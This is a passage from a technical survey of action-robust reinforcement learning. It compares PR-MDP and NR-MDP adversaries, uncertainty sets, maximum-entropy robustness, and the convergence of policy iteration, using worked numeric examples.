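*On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar example about a shop's stock. Demand may vary with the current stock level, but customers do not know how much the shop has just ordered. An adversary that knows the order size could make demand low whenever the order is large and high whenever it is small, which real customers could not do.

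A gust of wind or a bump in the floor fits the unaware adversary, because neither depends on which torque a robot's controller has just drawn. Friction and slack in a gearbox do depend on it, and so does an attacker who reads each command before altering it. Extra weight, the usual example for the NR-MDP, arguably belongs with these, because a heavy robot resists whichever way its motors push. If that resistance amounts to b = −a, the executed action is 0.9a − 0.1a = 0.8a, and the coin earns 0.64. The NR-MDP's guarantee of 0.81 doesn't apply here, because it covers only disturbances that are independent of the draw. A designer who expects this sort of resistance can use a deterministic policy instead of the coin, since its guarantee holds against either adversary.

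Grand-Clément points out that a random policy is also hard to explain to practitioners in a field such as medicine, because part of the decision depends on a random number generator.

### PR-MDP and NR-MDP compared

| | PR-MDP | NR-MDP |
|---|---|---|
| When the adversary interferes | at each step with probability α | at every step |
| Largest change to an action in [−1, 1] | 2 | 2α |
| Action set | compact | compact and convex |
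| Agent's best current action, given later values | the same as without a disturbance | may differ |
| Optimal policy | deterministic | may have to be stochastic, unless the adversary sees the drawn action |
| Typical disturbance | a sudden push | a steady force or unexpected weight |

The difference in the current action matters most near a limit. Consider a one-step task whose reward equals the executed action up to 0.5, then falls by 9 for each unit of overshoot. Without an adversary the agent chooses 0.5, and it does the same in a PR-MDP at any α below 1. In an NR-MDP with α = 0.1, choosing 0.5 lets the adversary push the executed action to 0.55, where the reward is only 0.05. The agent can guarantee more by choosing about 0.467. The executed action then lies between 0.32 and 0.52, and the reward is 0.32 at both ends. Because the reward is concave, a random policy could not guarantee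 more than this.

The models also differ in whether a policy's guarantee carries over to weaker disturbances. In a PR-MDP the guarantee covers every smaller α, and with added noise it covers every smaller ε, because a large bound permits small perturbations too. With blending, this is certain only if the policy is deterministic. An adversary of strength 0.1 can then imitate one of strength 0.05 by moving its own action halfway towards the agent's, which it can predict. It cannot do this if the agent's action is drawn at random. For example, if the reward is 1 when the executed action is between −0.95 and 0.95 and 0 otherwise, a policy that picks −1 or 1 with equal probability guarantees an expected reward of 0.5 at α = 0.1, because the adversary can push only one of the two actions out of bounds. With no adversary, both actions are out of bounds and the policy earns nothing. A guarantee at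 one strength therefore need not hold at a lower one, although this policy is a poor choice for this reward.

The same α can also differ in severity between the two models. With the squared reward and α = 0.1, the PR-MDP has a value of 0.9 · 1 + 0.1 · 0 = 0.9, against 0.81 for the NR-MDP. In the overshoot task, the PR-MDP has the lower value. Its adversary plays 1 when it gains control, which gives the agent a reward of −4, so the value is 0.9 · 0.5 − 0.1 · 4 = 0.05, against 0.32 for the NR-MDP. Occasional replacement, as in the PR-MDP, does more harm where a few extreme actions are disastrous, while constant blending, as in the NR-MDP, does more harm where good results require an extreme action.

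## Which errors in the model an action adversary covers

A designer who trains a robot in simulation usually worries about errors in the simulator rather than an actual adversary. The real robot may be heavier than the simulated one, or the real floor more slippery. The guarantees of PR-MDPs and NR-MDPs cover only those errors for which some policy of the adversary would make the simulated robot move and earn rewards exactly as the real one does. With such an error, the real robot earns at least the guaranteed value.

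### The PR-MDP as a robust MDP

Tessler and colleagues show that every PR-MDP is a robust MDP. From the agent's point of view, an adversary with policy π̄ changes what happens after the agent chooses a. The next state is s′ with probability

(1 − α) · P(s′ | s, a) + α · Σ π̄(b | s) · P(s′ | s, b),

and the expected reward is the same mixture of r(s, a) and the adversary's r(s, b).

Each policy π̄ gives one such model, and together these models form an uncertainty set. The optimal policy of the PR-MDP does best under the worst model in this set.

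The rewards and transitions must come from the same π̄. Tessler and colleagues define a set of transitions and a separate set of rewards, and a literal reading would let the adversary combine the reward of one action with the next state of another. Suppose one action gives a reward of −1 and leads to a state worth 5 after discounting, and another gives a reward of 0 and leads to a state worth 0. An adversary in control can hold the agent to 0. If it could combine the first action's reward with the second action's next state, it could hold the agent to −1, and the problem would no longer be a PR-MDP.

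The set is convex because the adversary can randomise, and rectangular because it can choose its action in each state separately. In the terms of *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026), the set is s-rectangular (one choice per state) and not sa-rectangular (one choice per state and action), because the adversary's replacement is the same whatever the agent chose. Allowing a different replacement for each chosen action would enlarge the set but not lower the optimal value, since the same replacement is worst whichever action the agent chose. Deterministic policies are always enough under sa-rectangularity, so this also explains why they are enough here.

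NR-MDPs are also robust MDPs. Their uncertainty set is s-rectangular if the adversary does not see the drawn action and sa-rectangular if it does, which follows from Grand-Clément's matching of robust MDPs with games.

In the three-state example with α = 0.1, the PR set contains models in which the probability of reaching the good state is between 0.74 and 0.80 for left and between 0.20 and 0.26 for right. The two probabilities rise and fall together, so the probability for left is always 0.54 higher.

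### Contamination by arbitrary next states

Wang and Zou (2021), in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty*, use a set that looks similar, the contamination model. With probability R, nature replaces the next state instead of the action:

(1 − R) · P(s′ | s, a) + R · q(s′),

where q can be any probability distribution over all states. *Policy Gradient Method For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2022) recommends this model for systems that suffer random perturbations, attacks or outliers in their data, and also because it keeps the mathematics simple. It remains in use: *Statistical Convergence of Transformer Encoder-Accelerated Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adopts it on the grounds that designers rarely know the exact uncertainty set.

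The worst q always puts all its weight on the worst state in the whole problem, so Wang and Zou's version of Q-learning needs no model of the transitions. After each observed step, it estimates the future value as (1 − R) times the value of the state that came next, plus R times the value of the worst state.

If R = α, the contamination set contains all the transition probabilities of the PR set, since q can equal the transition distribution of any replacement action. An action adversary can move the process only to states that some available action could reach, so the PR set does not contain all of the contamination set and is less pessimistic.

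The difference can change which policy is best. At α = 0.1, the walker in the earlier example avoids the ledge, worth −1, and takes the flat ground, worth 7.2. Contamination changes only transitions, so let each step now lead to a final state worth what the step used to pay (at best 10 on the ledge and 8 on the flat ground). With R = 0.1, the walker can then end up at the bottom of the cliff, worth −100, from anywhere:

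- ledge: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−100) = −1
- flat ground: 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × (−100) = −2.8

The walker now prefers the ledge. Contamination makes the flat ground look just as exposed to a fall, so going there brings no safety.

The same thing happens in every discounted problem with this set. Let m be the value of the worst state. The robust Bellman equation is

V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ(1 − R) · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′) ] + γRm.

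The last term is the same in every state, so it lowers all values equally and does not affect the choice of action. Without it, the equation is an ordinary Bellman equation with discount factor γ(1 − R) instead of γ. Guarding against arbitrary next states therefore only makes the agent discount future rewards more heavily. A PR-MDP, by contrast, distinguishes exposed states from safe ones, because the worst available action differs between states.

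Other papers use narrower sets. *On Practical Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2023) lets contamination lead only to states neighbouring the current one. *Scalable Robust MCTS with Anytime Deterministic Optimality Guarantees* (2026), which concerns planning by tree search, limits the total-variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences) between the true and assumed transition probabilities. Its set also excludes any next state that the assumed model rules out for the chosen action. The set suits the error tested there, a wrong probability of slipping, because that error changes how likely each outcome is but not which outcomes are possible. The set would be useless in a deterministic simulator, because each action has only one possible outcome and the set would therefore allow no error.

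Without that restriction, a total-variation ball of radius R contains the contamination set with the same R, as Wang and Zou note. The ball is therefore at least as conservative, since a larger set cannot raise the worst-case value. Wang and Zou mistakenly conclude that it is less conservative.

The table compares these sets in the three-state example. A neighbour here is any state that some action can lead to in one step.

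| Uncertainty set of size 0.1 | Probability that left leads to good | Guaranteed value of the start |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 3.79 |
| PR-MDP | 0.74 to 0.80 | 3.51 |
| Contamination by neighbouring states | 0.72 to 0.82 | 3.41 |
| Total variation, no new next states | 0.70 to 0.90 | 3.32 |
| Contamination by any state | 0.72 to 0.82 | 3.26 |
| Total variation, any next state | 0.70 to 0.90 | 3.17 |

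The last two values are lowest because the process can then go to the bad state when it should return to the start. No action in the example has that effect.

### A ball around the policy

Total variation can also measure how far the executed policy is from the agent's own. Liu and colleagues point out that this distance is never more than α in a PR-MDP.

When the agent's policy is deterministic, the policies a PR adversary can produce are exactly those in the ball of total variation radius α around it. If the agent always chooses action a, both sets consist of the policies that execute a with probability at least 1 − α. For a stochastic policy, the ball also contains policies the adversary cannot produce. For example, if the agent chooses between two actions with equal probability and α = 0.1, the adversary can lower the probability of the better action only to 0.45, whereas the ball includes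 a policy that chooses it with probability 0.40.

The larger ball does not change the optimal value. Whatever the agent does, an adversary limited only by the ball can move a share α of the probability from the agent's best actions to the worst one, so the agent's value is at most the solution of the PR-MDP's optimality equation. The best deterministic policy attains this bound. The optimal policy of a PR-MDP is therefore also optimal when the designer knows only that the executed policy is within α of the chosen one.

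### Why a lasting change of mass is outside the PR set

In a PR-MDP, the agent's chosen action goes through with probability 1 − α, so each outcome of that action keeps at least 1 − α times its simulated probability. Many robot simulators are deterministic, so each action has only one outcome. If α = 0.1, that outcome must still happen at least 90% of the time.

A robot heavier than the simulated one breaks this condition. If it weighs 5% more, it moves slightly less at every step in which its motors push, so the simulated outcome never happens at those steps, and no α below 1 covers the error. The same is true if the robot is only 0.1% too heavy. Contamination and total-variation sets share this weakness because they measure how often the outcome differs, not by how much.

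Random noise in the dynamics helps a total-variation set cover small model errors, but it does not help the PR set. Suppose the next position follows a normal distribution and extra mass shifts its mean by a tenth of a standard deviation. The total-variation distance between the original and shifted distributions is about 0.04. The PR set, however, requires every outcome to keep at least 1 − α of its original probability, and far out in one tail the shifted curve falls below any fixed fraction of the original.

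A policy trained in a PR-MDP may still do well on a heavier robot, as it did in some of Tessler and colleagues' tests. For example, it may have learned to avoid positions in which one bad step means a fall, and avoiding them also helps a heavier robot. The worst-case theorem does not guarantee such gains, which come from generalisation.

### How much extra mass noisy actions cover

Tessler and colleagues cite the control literature for the idea that extra mass acts like an opposing push, but they do not calculate how much extra mass a given α covers. The calculation takes only a few lines for the simplest possible robot.

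Let a motor push a point mass with a force u between −1 and 1, and let the simulated mass be 1, so that the acceleration is u. If the true mass is 1 + e, the acceleration is u / (1 + e). The simulated mass would accelerate equally if the executed force were u / (1 + e) instead of u. The NR adversary can produce any executed force between (1 − α)u − α and (1 − α)u + α, so it can imitate the true mass whenever

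(1 − α)u − α ≤ u / (1 + e) ≤ (1 − α)u + α.

For a heavier mass and a positive force, only the left-hand inequality matters, and it is hardest to satisfy at full force. Setting u = 1 gives

1 + e ≤ 1 / (1 − 2α).

At α = 0.1 the limit is 1.25, so the NR-MDP covers masses up to 25% heavier at every action. The limit is 11% at α = 0.05 and 67% at α = 0.2. Gentler pushes leave more room:

| Chosen force | Executed force at α = 0.1 | Lightest mass covered | Heaviest mass covered |
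|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 to 1 | 1 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 to 0.55 | 0.91 | 1.43 |
| 0.2 | 0.08 to 0.28 | 0.71 | 2.5 |
| 0.1 | −0.01 to 0.19 | 0.53 | no limit |

At full force, a lighter robot accelerates more than the simulated one can. The NR-MDP can't reproduce this because a blend of two allowed actions never exceeds the motor's limit. It covers a mass 10% lighter only while the chosen force stays below about 0.47. Noise added directly to the action covers lighter masses at full force too, if the simulator accepts forces above the motor's limit. With an additive bound of ε = 0.1, the executed force at u = 1 ranges from 0.9 to 1.1, which corresponds to masses from 0.91 to 1.11.

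To imitate a mass that is 25% heavier, the adversary must play −u, the negative of the agent's action. It needs to know u to do this, so the guarantee requires either a deterministic policy or an adversary that sees the drawn action.

The match also requires that rewards depend only on the motion. If the reward penalizes motor effort, the heavier robot's penalty is based on the full force u, but the NR-MDP's penalty is based only on the executed force, 0.8u. The guarantee then leaves out part of the heavier robot's penalty.

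Air resistance reduces the extra mass that the adversary can cover, because drag slows a heavy body less. Gravity has no such effect, since heavy and light bodies fall equally fast. Suppose drag equals the motor's full force at top speed, and the robot then brakes with u = −1. Motor and drag together decelerate the simulated robot at a rate of 2, and one that is 25% heavier at 1.6. With α = 0.1, the adversary can weaken the motor's braking force only to −0.8, which still gives a deceleration of 1.8. At this speed, the adversary covers only about 11% of extra mass.

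For a robot with several rigid parts, the calculation still works if every part becomes heavier by the same fraction and the joints have no friction or springs. It fails if the robot carries a load on its torso, because no single scaling of the motor commands reproduces the effect of extra weight in one place.

### Forces that no motor can produce

If a cart's motor can only drive it along a straight line, no command can move it sideways. Neither model therefore covers a crosswind that pushes the cart off the line, even at α = 1.

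Legged robots have the same limitation whenever they leave the ground. In the air, a robot's motors can bend its joints but cannot change the path of its centre of mass. A shove in mid-hop does change that path, so no action adversary can imitate it. When a foot is on the ground, the leg motors can move the body and produce some of the effects of a shove. The PR-MDP is commonly described as a model of sudden pushes, but this is accurate only for pushes whose effects the robot's own motors could produce.

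Kamalaruban and colleagues state that NR-MDPs cover only those changes in the dynamics that changed actions can simulate. Their two examples of what this leaves out are the RARL adversary, which has its own set of forces separate from the agent's actions, and changes in what the robot sees, such as different lighting. An action adversary covers fewer errors, but it needs only the ability to send a different command, not control over the simulator's physics.

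H-infinity control, a branch of robust control, designs a controller that limits how much a disturbance of a given total energy can throw the system off. One can see this as a game against the disturbance, and Kamalaruban and colleagues credit the H-infinity literature with noticing that robustness to a changed environment and robustness to changed actions can be equivalent. Newton's law shows the idea for a heavier mass. If the true mass is (1 + e)m, then

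(1 + e) · m · acceleration = u,

which is the same as

m · acceleration = u − e · m · acceleration.

The robot moves as the simulated one would with an extra force opposing its acceleration. For e = 0.25, this force is a fifth of u, as calculated above.

Despite this link, the guarantees in one field do not carry over to the other. H-infinity control lets the designer choose where the disturbance enters, so it can include a crosswind. It also limits the disturbance's total energy over the run instead of its size at each step. Traditional robust control aims to keep the system stable, whatever the reward, while an action-robust MDP guarantees an amount of reward.

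### Robustness from randomness alone

An agent can also gain some robustness without training against an adversary. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning rewards the agent for acting unpredictably by adding the policy's entropy, multiplied by a coefficient, to the reward at each step. The entropy is the average of −log π(a | s) over the agent's actions, and the coefficient sets how strongly randomness is rewarded. Many researchers had observed or conjectured that the resulting policies are robust. In *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, Eysenbach and Levine (2021) set out to prove this and to describe which disturbances the policies are robust to.

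They begin with changes to the reward. In their example, the agent chooses once between two actions that pay 2 and 1. An adversary replaces these rewards with r₁ and r₂, subject to

log( exp(2 − r₁) + exp(1 − r₂) ) ≤ ε,

so it can lower one reward further only if it lowers the other less. With the entropy coefficient set to 1, the worst expected reward in this set equals the original expected reward plus the entropy of the policy, minus ε. Since ε is fixed, the policy with the highest entropy-augmented reward is also the most robust one.

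For ε = 1, an agent that always takes the first action guarantees a reward of 1. The maximum-entropy policy takes it with probability 0.73 and guarantees about 1.31. The adversary can push the first action's reward down to 1 only by making the second action's very large, which would benefit an agent that sometimes takes the second action.

Changes to the dynamics need a different reward in training. If the task lasts T steps and its rewards r are all positive, Eysenbach and Levine train on (log r) / T plus the entropy of the next state, with the policy's entropy added as usual. Call the expected total J. The adversary may then replace the transition probabilities P with any P̃ for which the expected sum, over the states the agent visits, of

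log Σ P(s′ | s, a) / P̃(s′ | s, a)

is at most ε, where the inner sum runs over all actions and next states. Because a logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms, the agent's expected reward under P̃ is at least

T · exp(J − ε).

Eysenbach and Levine's printed theorem leaves out the −ε, and without it the theorem fails in very simple cases. One such case has a single step, a single next state, and two equally likely actions that each give a reward of 1. By the printed bound, the reward with its entropy bonus should be at least 2, but it is 1 + log 2 ≈ 1.69.

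With the correction, the bound is conservative. For the set to include even the original dynamics, ε must be at least as large as all the entropy in J. The guarantee is then at most T times the geometric mean of the rewards, which a single low reward can sharply reduce. For example, if two steps give rewards of 1 and 0.01, the total reward is 1.01, but the bound cannot exceed 0.2.

The set of disturbances differs from an action adversary's in three ways. It does not depend on the motors, so it can include a gust that occasionally blows a cart sideways. The limit ε applies to the whole run, so the disturbance can be large in a few states if it is small in the rest, whereas α limits the adversary separately at each step. The set also grows with the policy's randomness. Eysenbach and Levine show that for discrete actions ε is at least T times the policy's average entropy, and they conclude that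 a designer who wants more robustness should raise the entropy coefficient.

Deterministic dynamics are a problem here, as they are for the PR set. If a change makes a previously possible outcome impossible, the ratio P / P̃ is infinite and no finite ε allows the change. A lasting change of mass in a deterministic simulator does this, and so does a new wall across the robot's path. In Eysenbach and Levine's worked example with normally distributed noise, the adversary shifts the mean of the next state and widens the noise. Without the widening, the ratio would grow without limit in one tail.

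The experiments went beyond what the theorem covers. One task was to push a puck to a goal. The policy from standard training always took the same route and nearly always hit an obstacle that the experimenters added after training. The maximum-entropy policy had learned many routes, some of which still worked. In another task, a robot had to insert a peg into a hole, and a search procedure looked for the most harmful displacement of the hole. Both policies succeeded almost every time when the displacement was small, but only the maximum-entropy policy still succeeded at 1.5 and 2 centimetres. An action adversary could not have prepared the robot for this by imitating the displacement, because none of the robot's motors moves the hole.

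Adding random noise to an ordinary policy did not have the same effect. In a navigation task with penalized areas near the start, the noisy policy got around a new obstacle but also strayed into those areas. The maximum-entropy policy was nearly deterministic where a mistake carried a large penalty and became more random later in the run.

Eysenbach and Levine compared their maximum-entropy approach with PR-MDPs and NR-MDPs on robots whose mass had been changed. Their approach did at least as well, but only with a large entropy coefficient. They note that the next-state entropy in the training reward is hard to estimate unless the noise is the same everywhere, in which case that term can be ignored. They also do not know how the set of perturbations covered by their theory relates to the sets used in H-infinity control, so maximum-entropy policies may lack the robustness that control engineers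 usually require.

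## Policy iteration for action-robust problems

Policy iteration can solve a PR-MDP when the rewards and transition probabilities are known and the states fit in a table. Tessler and colleagues call their algorithm Probabilistic Robust Policy Iteration (PR-PI). They also give a soft version, in which the adversary changes its policy gradually.

### A best response and a greedy step

PR-PI starts from any policy for the adversary and repeats two steps:

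1. The agent computes a best response, which is the policy with the highest value against the adversary's current policy.
2. The adversary takes a greedy step. In every state it switches to the action b with the lowest Q(s, b), calculated from the values found in step 1.

The algorithm stops when step 2 changes nothing, and it returns the agent's latest policy.

Step 1 holds the adversary's policy fixed and solves the whole resulting MDP, which any MDP algorithm can do. Step 2 takes much less computation because it looks only one step ahead. It compares the adversary's actions, assuming that both players then return to their current policies.

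If the adversary cannot improve its policy, its action minimises Q(s, b) in every state, while the agent's action maximises Q(s, a). The values then satisfy the PR-MDP's optimality equation, so both policies are optimal.

The earlier walker example illustrates policy iteration at α = 0.1. As before, the walker's last step gives a reward of 10 or −100 on the ledge and 8 or 0 on the flat ground. Suppose the adversary starts with a harmless policy of heading for the ledge and always stepping forward.

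| Round | Adversary at start / ledge / flat | Agent's best response at start | Value of ledge | Value of flat | Value of start | What the agent's policy guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ledge / forward / forward | ledge | 10 | 8 | 10 | −1 |
| 2 | flat / step off / stay | flat | −1 | 7.2 | 7.2 | 6.38 |
| 3 | ledge / step off / stay | flat | −1 | 7.2 | 6.38 | 6.38 |

After round 1 the adversary learns to step off the ledge and to stay put on the flat ground. But in the start state it diverts the walker to the flat ground, because the values it used (10 and 8) were still computed for harmless moves later on. It corrects this after round 2, when the ledge is worth −1. Round 3 changes nothing, which confirms that the agent's policy from round 2 was already optimal.

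The value of the start state falls from 10 to 7.2 to 6.38. Each value is what the agent earns against the adversary's current policy, so the values are too high until the final round. An agent that stopped after round 1 would expect 10, but the adversary could hold it to −1.

Tessler and colleagues note that the roles can be swapped, with the adversary computing the full best response and the agent taking the greedy step. The values then rise towards the optimum, and each value is exactly what the agent's current policy guarantees. This order is safer for a designer who may have to stop early.

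Each iteration would take even less computation if both players took greedy steps and skipped the best response, but in general zero-sum Markov games this method may never converge. *Smoothing Policy Iteration for Zero-sum Markov Games* (2022) gives an example with two actions per player in which the computed value alternates between −12 and −4. The true value, calculated from the numbers in the example, is −8. *A New Policy Iteration Algorithm For Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2023) modifies the method so that it converges in every discounted zero-sum game.

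### The soft version as a Frank-Wolfe step

In Soft PR-PI the agent still computes a full best response, but the adversary moves only a fraction η of the way to the greedy policy:

new policy = (1 − η) · old policy + η · greedy policy.

With η = 1, this is PR-PI. With η = 0.1, the adversary's new policy follows the old one with probability 0.9 and the greedy one with probability 0.1.

Tessler and colleagues derive this update from the gradient of the value, which connects it to neural networks, since those also learn from gradients. An ordinary gradient step would subtract a multiple of the gradient from the adversary's probabilities, which might leave some of them negative or make their sum differ from 1. The Frank-Wolfe method, published in 1956, avoids this. It approximates the function to be minimised with a linear one that has the same gradient, finds the allowed point where the linear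 function is lowest, and moves part of the way there. A mixture of two policies is always a policy, so the adversary's policy stays in the allowed set.

Proposition 2 of Tessler and colleagues says that the point Frank-Wolfe aims for is the greedy policy. To see why, consider how the agent's value changes when the adversary puts slightly more probability on action b in state s. By the policy gradient theorem, a standard result in reinforcement learning, the rate of change is

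α · d(s) · Q(s, b),

where d(s) is the expected discounted number of visits to s. The linear function is therefore the sum of

α · d(s) · π̄(b | s) · Q(s, b)

over all states and actions. The adversary can minimise this separately in each state. Since α · d(s) is the same for every action in a state, the minimum puts all the probability on the action with the lowest Q(s, b), which is what the greedy step does.

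This argument needs d(s) to be positive. In round 1 of the example, both players head for the ledge and the walker never reaches the flat ground. The gradient there is therefore zero for both actions, and it gives the adversary no reason to prefer staying to stepping forward. On the ledge, the gradient is 0.1 × 10 = 1 for stepping forward and 0.1 × (−100) = −10 for stepping off, and the adversary correctly picks stepping off. *On the Linear Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods for Finite MDPs* (Bhandari and Russo, 2020) studies the same link for a single agent and rules out the problem by giving every state a positive probability of being the starting state.

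### How fast the values converge

Theorem 3 of Tessler and colleagues states that each round of Soft PR-PI multiplies the largest error in the values by at most

1 − η + γη.

Their proof extends a single-agent argument from Scherrer's *Approximate Policy Iteration Schemes* (2014). The proof for the PR-MDP is short. V denotes the values in the current round, V* denotes the optimal values, and B(V) denotes the right-hand side of the PR-MDP's optimality equation with the Q-values computed from V.

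- V is never below V*, because the agent is responding to one particular adversary and cannot do worse than against the most damaging one.
- Suppose the adversary uses its new policy for a single step and the old values apply afterwards. With probability 1 − η it acts as before, which gives V, and with probability η it acts greedily, which gives B(V). The result is (1 − η) · V + η · B(V). This is at most V, since a greedy adversary does at least as much damage as the old one.
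- Using the new policy for a second step, a third and so on can only lower the values further. The next round's values are therefore at most (1 − η) · V + η · B(V).
- Subtract V*, which equals B(V*). The first part of the error is (1 − η) times the old error. The second is η times the gap between B(V) and B(V*), which is at most γ times the old error. Adding them gives the factor.

The strength α does not appear in the factor. The discount factor matters far more, as these numbers for γ = 0.99 show:

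| η | Factor per round | Rounds guaranteed to halve the error | Rounds guaranteed to cut it to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 69 | 459 |
| 0.5 | 0.995 | 139 | 919 |
| 0.1 | 0.999 | 693 | 4,603 |

These are worst-case figures. With finitely many actions and no ties, the greedy policy eventually stops changing. From then on, at η = 0.1, the weight on the adversary's old actions shrinks by a tenth in each round. The error soon shrinks at about the same rate, halving about every 7 rounds instead of every 693. Because the old weight never reaches zero, the soft version needs a stopping rule.

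The theorem is about the error in the computed values, but the agent's policy can be further from optimal than the values are. If the values are too high by at most e, the policy's guaranteed reward is within γe / (1 − γ) of the optimum. At γ = 0.99 this bound is 99e, so getting a policy within 1 of the optimum may require values accurate to about 0.01.

### Why one might prefer small steps

When values are calculated exactly, the guarantee gives no reason to choose η below 1. Bhandari and Russo derive the same factor for a single agent and stress that large steps are faster, but add that small steps may be critical in practice, where values are only estimated.

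The walker example shows how a small step size η can help. Suppose the adversary has reached its final policy, and an estimation error then makes stepping forward on the ledge look more damaging than stepping off. At η = 1, the adversary switches completely to stepping forward, so the ledge seems to be worth 10 and the agent goes back to it. At η = 0.1, the adversary still steps off with probability 0.9, so the ledge is worth 10 − 110 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.1. The agent stays on the flat ground, and the adversary can correct its mistake in the next round.

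Single-agent theory supports this intuition. Conservative policy iteration, which Kakade and Langford introduced in 2002, also mixes each greedy policy into the old one. *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration Beyond the Tabular Case* (2025) gives a rule for choosing the step size, which is larger when the estimated improvement is larger, and smaller when γ is close to 1 or the greedy policy differs a lot from the current one. Scherrer points out that the memory needed to store the mixture grows with the number of rounds. A table avoids this growth by storing the mixed probabilities directly, but an exact mixture of neural networks would require keeping every network.

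Tessler and colleagues expect Soft PR-PI to be less sensitive to errors than PR-PI for the same reason, but did not prove it. In conservative policy iteration, a small step changes the policy, and therefore the states the agent visits, only slightly. But in Soft PR-PI the agent recomputes its best response in every round, so its behaviour can change greatly after a small change by the adversary.

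This happens to the walker at η = 0.1, starting again from the harmless adversary:

| Adversary's updates so far | Probability that the adversary steps off | Value of ledge | Value of flat | Agent's choice at start | Value of start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 8 | ledge | 10 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 8.90 | 7.92 | ledge | 8.89 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 7.91 | 7.85 | ledge | 7.91 |
| 3 | 0.271 | 7.02 | 7.78 | flat | 7.73 |

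Between the second and third updates, the probability that the adversary steps off when it has control rises by only 0.08, but the probability that the walker ends up on the ledge drops from 98% to 7%. An error analysis in the style of conservative policy iteration relies on such jumps not happening. Tessler and colleagues left the effect of approximation errors to future work.

### Where the scheme breaks for the NR-MDP

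In an NR-MDP the adversary's best action can depend on the agent's, so a simple greedy step is not enough. The improvement step becomes a small game in every state:

min over q of max over a of E[ Q(s, (1 − α)a + αb) ],

where q is a probability distribution over the adversary's actions and b is drawn from q. With this step in place of the greedy one, policy iteration converges for the NR-MDP as well, and Tessler and colleagues state that the error again shrinks by at least the factor γ per round.

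The gradient identifies the adversary's most damaging action against the agent's current policy, but it does not account for the agent's next reply, so it does not solve this game. The earlier squared-reward example, in which the agent can guarantee at most 0.81 per step at α = 0.1, shows this failure.

Suppose the adversary starts at b = 1. The agent's best response is a = 1, which earns 1. The most damaging action against a = 1 is b = −1, so at η = 1 the adversary switches to it. The agent responds with a = −1 and again earns 1. Both players keep switching between 1 and −1 forever, and the computed value stays at 1.

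Small steps help only partly. At η = 0.1, the adversary builds up a mixture of −1 and 1, and the value settles near 0.83. Shrinking the steps over time lowers it only to 0.82. The adversary's optimal action is 0, but it never tries 0 because either −1 or 1 always does more damage to the action the agent has just chosen. At the optimum, the agent has two equally good replies, −1 and 1, but each gradient is calculated against only one of them.

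Small steps do work if the reward is −x² for an executed action x. The adversary should then choose −1 and 1 with equal probability. Small steps lead it to this mixture, to which the agent has only one best reply. At η = 1, the adversary would still jump between −1 and 1. Whether the gradient is good enough therefore depends on the shape of the Q-function.

Solving the game exactly is practical only when each player has few actions. Linear programming solves a one-step zero-sum game in polynomial time (*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, 2026). But a robot with eight motors and ten force levels per motor has 100 million actions, and policy iteration would have to solve a game of that size in every state. Tessler and colleagues therefore use the soft scheme for both models in their robot experiments and call it a heuristic for the NR-MDP. Nie and colleagues later built the worst perturbation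 into the evaluation of the agent's policy instead.

### How many rounds policy iteration can take

The contraction factor says how quickly the error shrinks, but not when the algorithm finds an exactly optimal policy. For turn-based games with finitely many states and actions, Hansen and colleagues proved a bound on this. In a game with n states and m actions in total, policy iteration stops after at most

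(m + 1) · (1 + log(n² / (1 − γ)) / log(1 / γ))

rounds. The idea is that in every round some action is responsible for a large share of the remaining error. Once the error has shrunk enough, that action can no longer be in use, so it has dropped out for good. Each block of rounds eliminates at least one action in this way, and there are only m to eliminate. The proof also needs a rule for ties, which is that a player keeps its current action whenever no other is strictly better.

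This bound applies to PR-PI with η = 1 and finitely many actions, because policy iteration takes the same steps on the PR-MDP's turn-based form, which has two copies of each state and the same discount factor. For 1,000 states, 10 actions per state and γ = 0.99, n is 2,000, m is 20,000 and the bound is about 39 million rounds. This is very loose, since the contraction alone cuts the error to a millionth of its initial value within 1,375 rounds. It is still far smaller than the adversary's number of deterministic policies, 10¹⁰⁰⁰.

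For a fixed γ, the result makes policy iteration strongly polynomial, meaning that the number of arithmetic operations is bounded by a polynomial in the numbers of states and actions, however many digits the rewards and probabilities have. The bound grows without limit as γ approaches 1. *Simple Strategy-Iteration with Dantzig's Rule is not Strongly Polynomial* (2026) reports a result by Zhong and Ye that policy iteration can take exponentially many rounds if γ is part of the input, even in an MDP without randomness. This also affects PR-PI if it uses ordinary policy iteration to compute the agent's best response. According to *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, no polynomial algorithm was known as of October 2026 for turn-based discounted games with γ in the input. The coin-toss games that come from PR-MDPs could be easier than the general case.

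Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) prove a comparable result for robust MDPs in *Strongly Polynomial Time Complexity of Policy Iteration for $L_{\infty}$ Robust MDPs*. They show that policy iteration is strongly polynomial for fixed γ when the uncertainty sets let each transition probability differ from its estimate by up to a given amount, chosen separately for each state and action. *On the Complexity of Discounted Robust MDPs with $L_p$ Uncertainty Sets* (2026) also covers sets that limit the sum of the absolute differences, as the total-variation ball does.

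The theorem on turn-based games does not imply a polynomial bound for the first kind of set, although an earlier paper claimed it did. The game would need one adversary action for every corner of the uncertainty set, and the number of corners can be exponential in the number of states. The adversary in a PR-MDP needs only the original actions, so the older theorem is enough for PR-MDPs and the 2026 results add nothing in this case.

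For the NR-MDP, the bound holds with √γ in place of γ if the adversary sees the agent's sampled action and both players have finite action sets. If the adversary does not see the sampled action, the players move simultaneously and none of these bounds applies. With continuous actions, the bounds do not apply to either model, and only the contraction result remains.

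## Learning a robust policy from samples in small problems

Policy iteration needs the rewards and transition probabilities as input. An agent that doesn't know them has to estimate values from the steps it takes. An ordinary learner can stop trying an action once it is clearly not the best. But the PR-MDP's optimality equation also contains the minimum of Q(s, b), so a robust learner has to keep trying bad actions to find out how bad the worst one is.

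### Robust temporal-difference learning

Temporal-difference (TD) learning corrects an estimate after every step, using the estimated value of the next state in place of the rewards still to come. Q-learning is one such method. Klima and colleagues changed how it values the next state. After taking action a in state s, receiving reward r and arriving in s′, their agent updates

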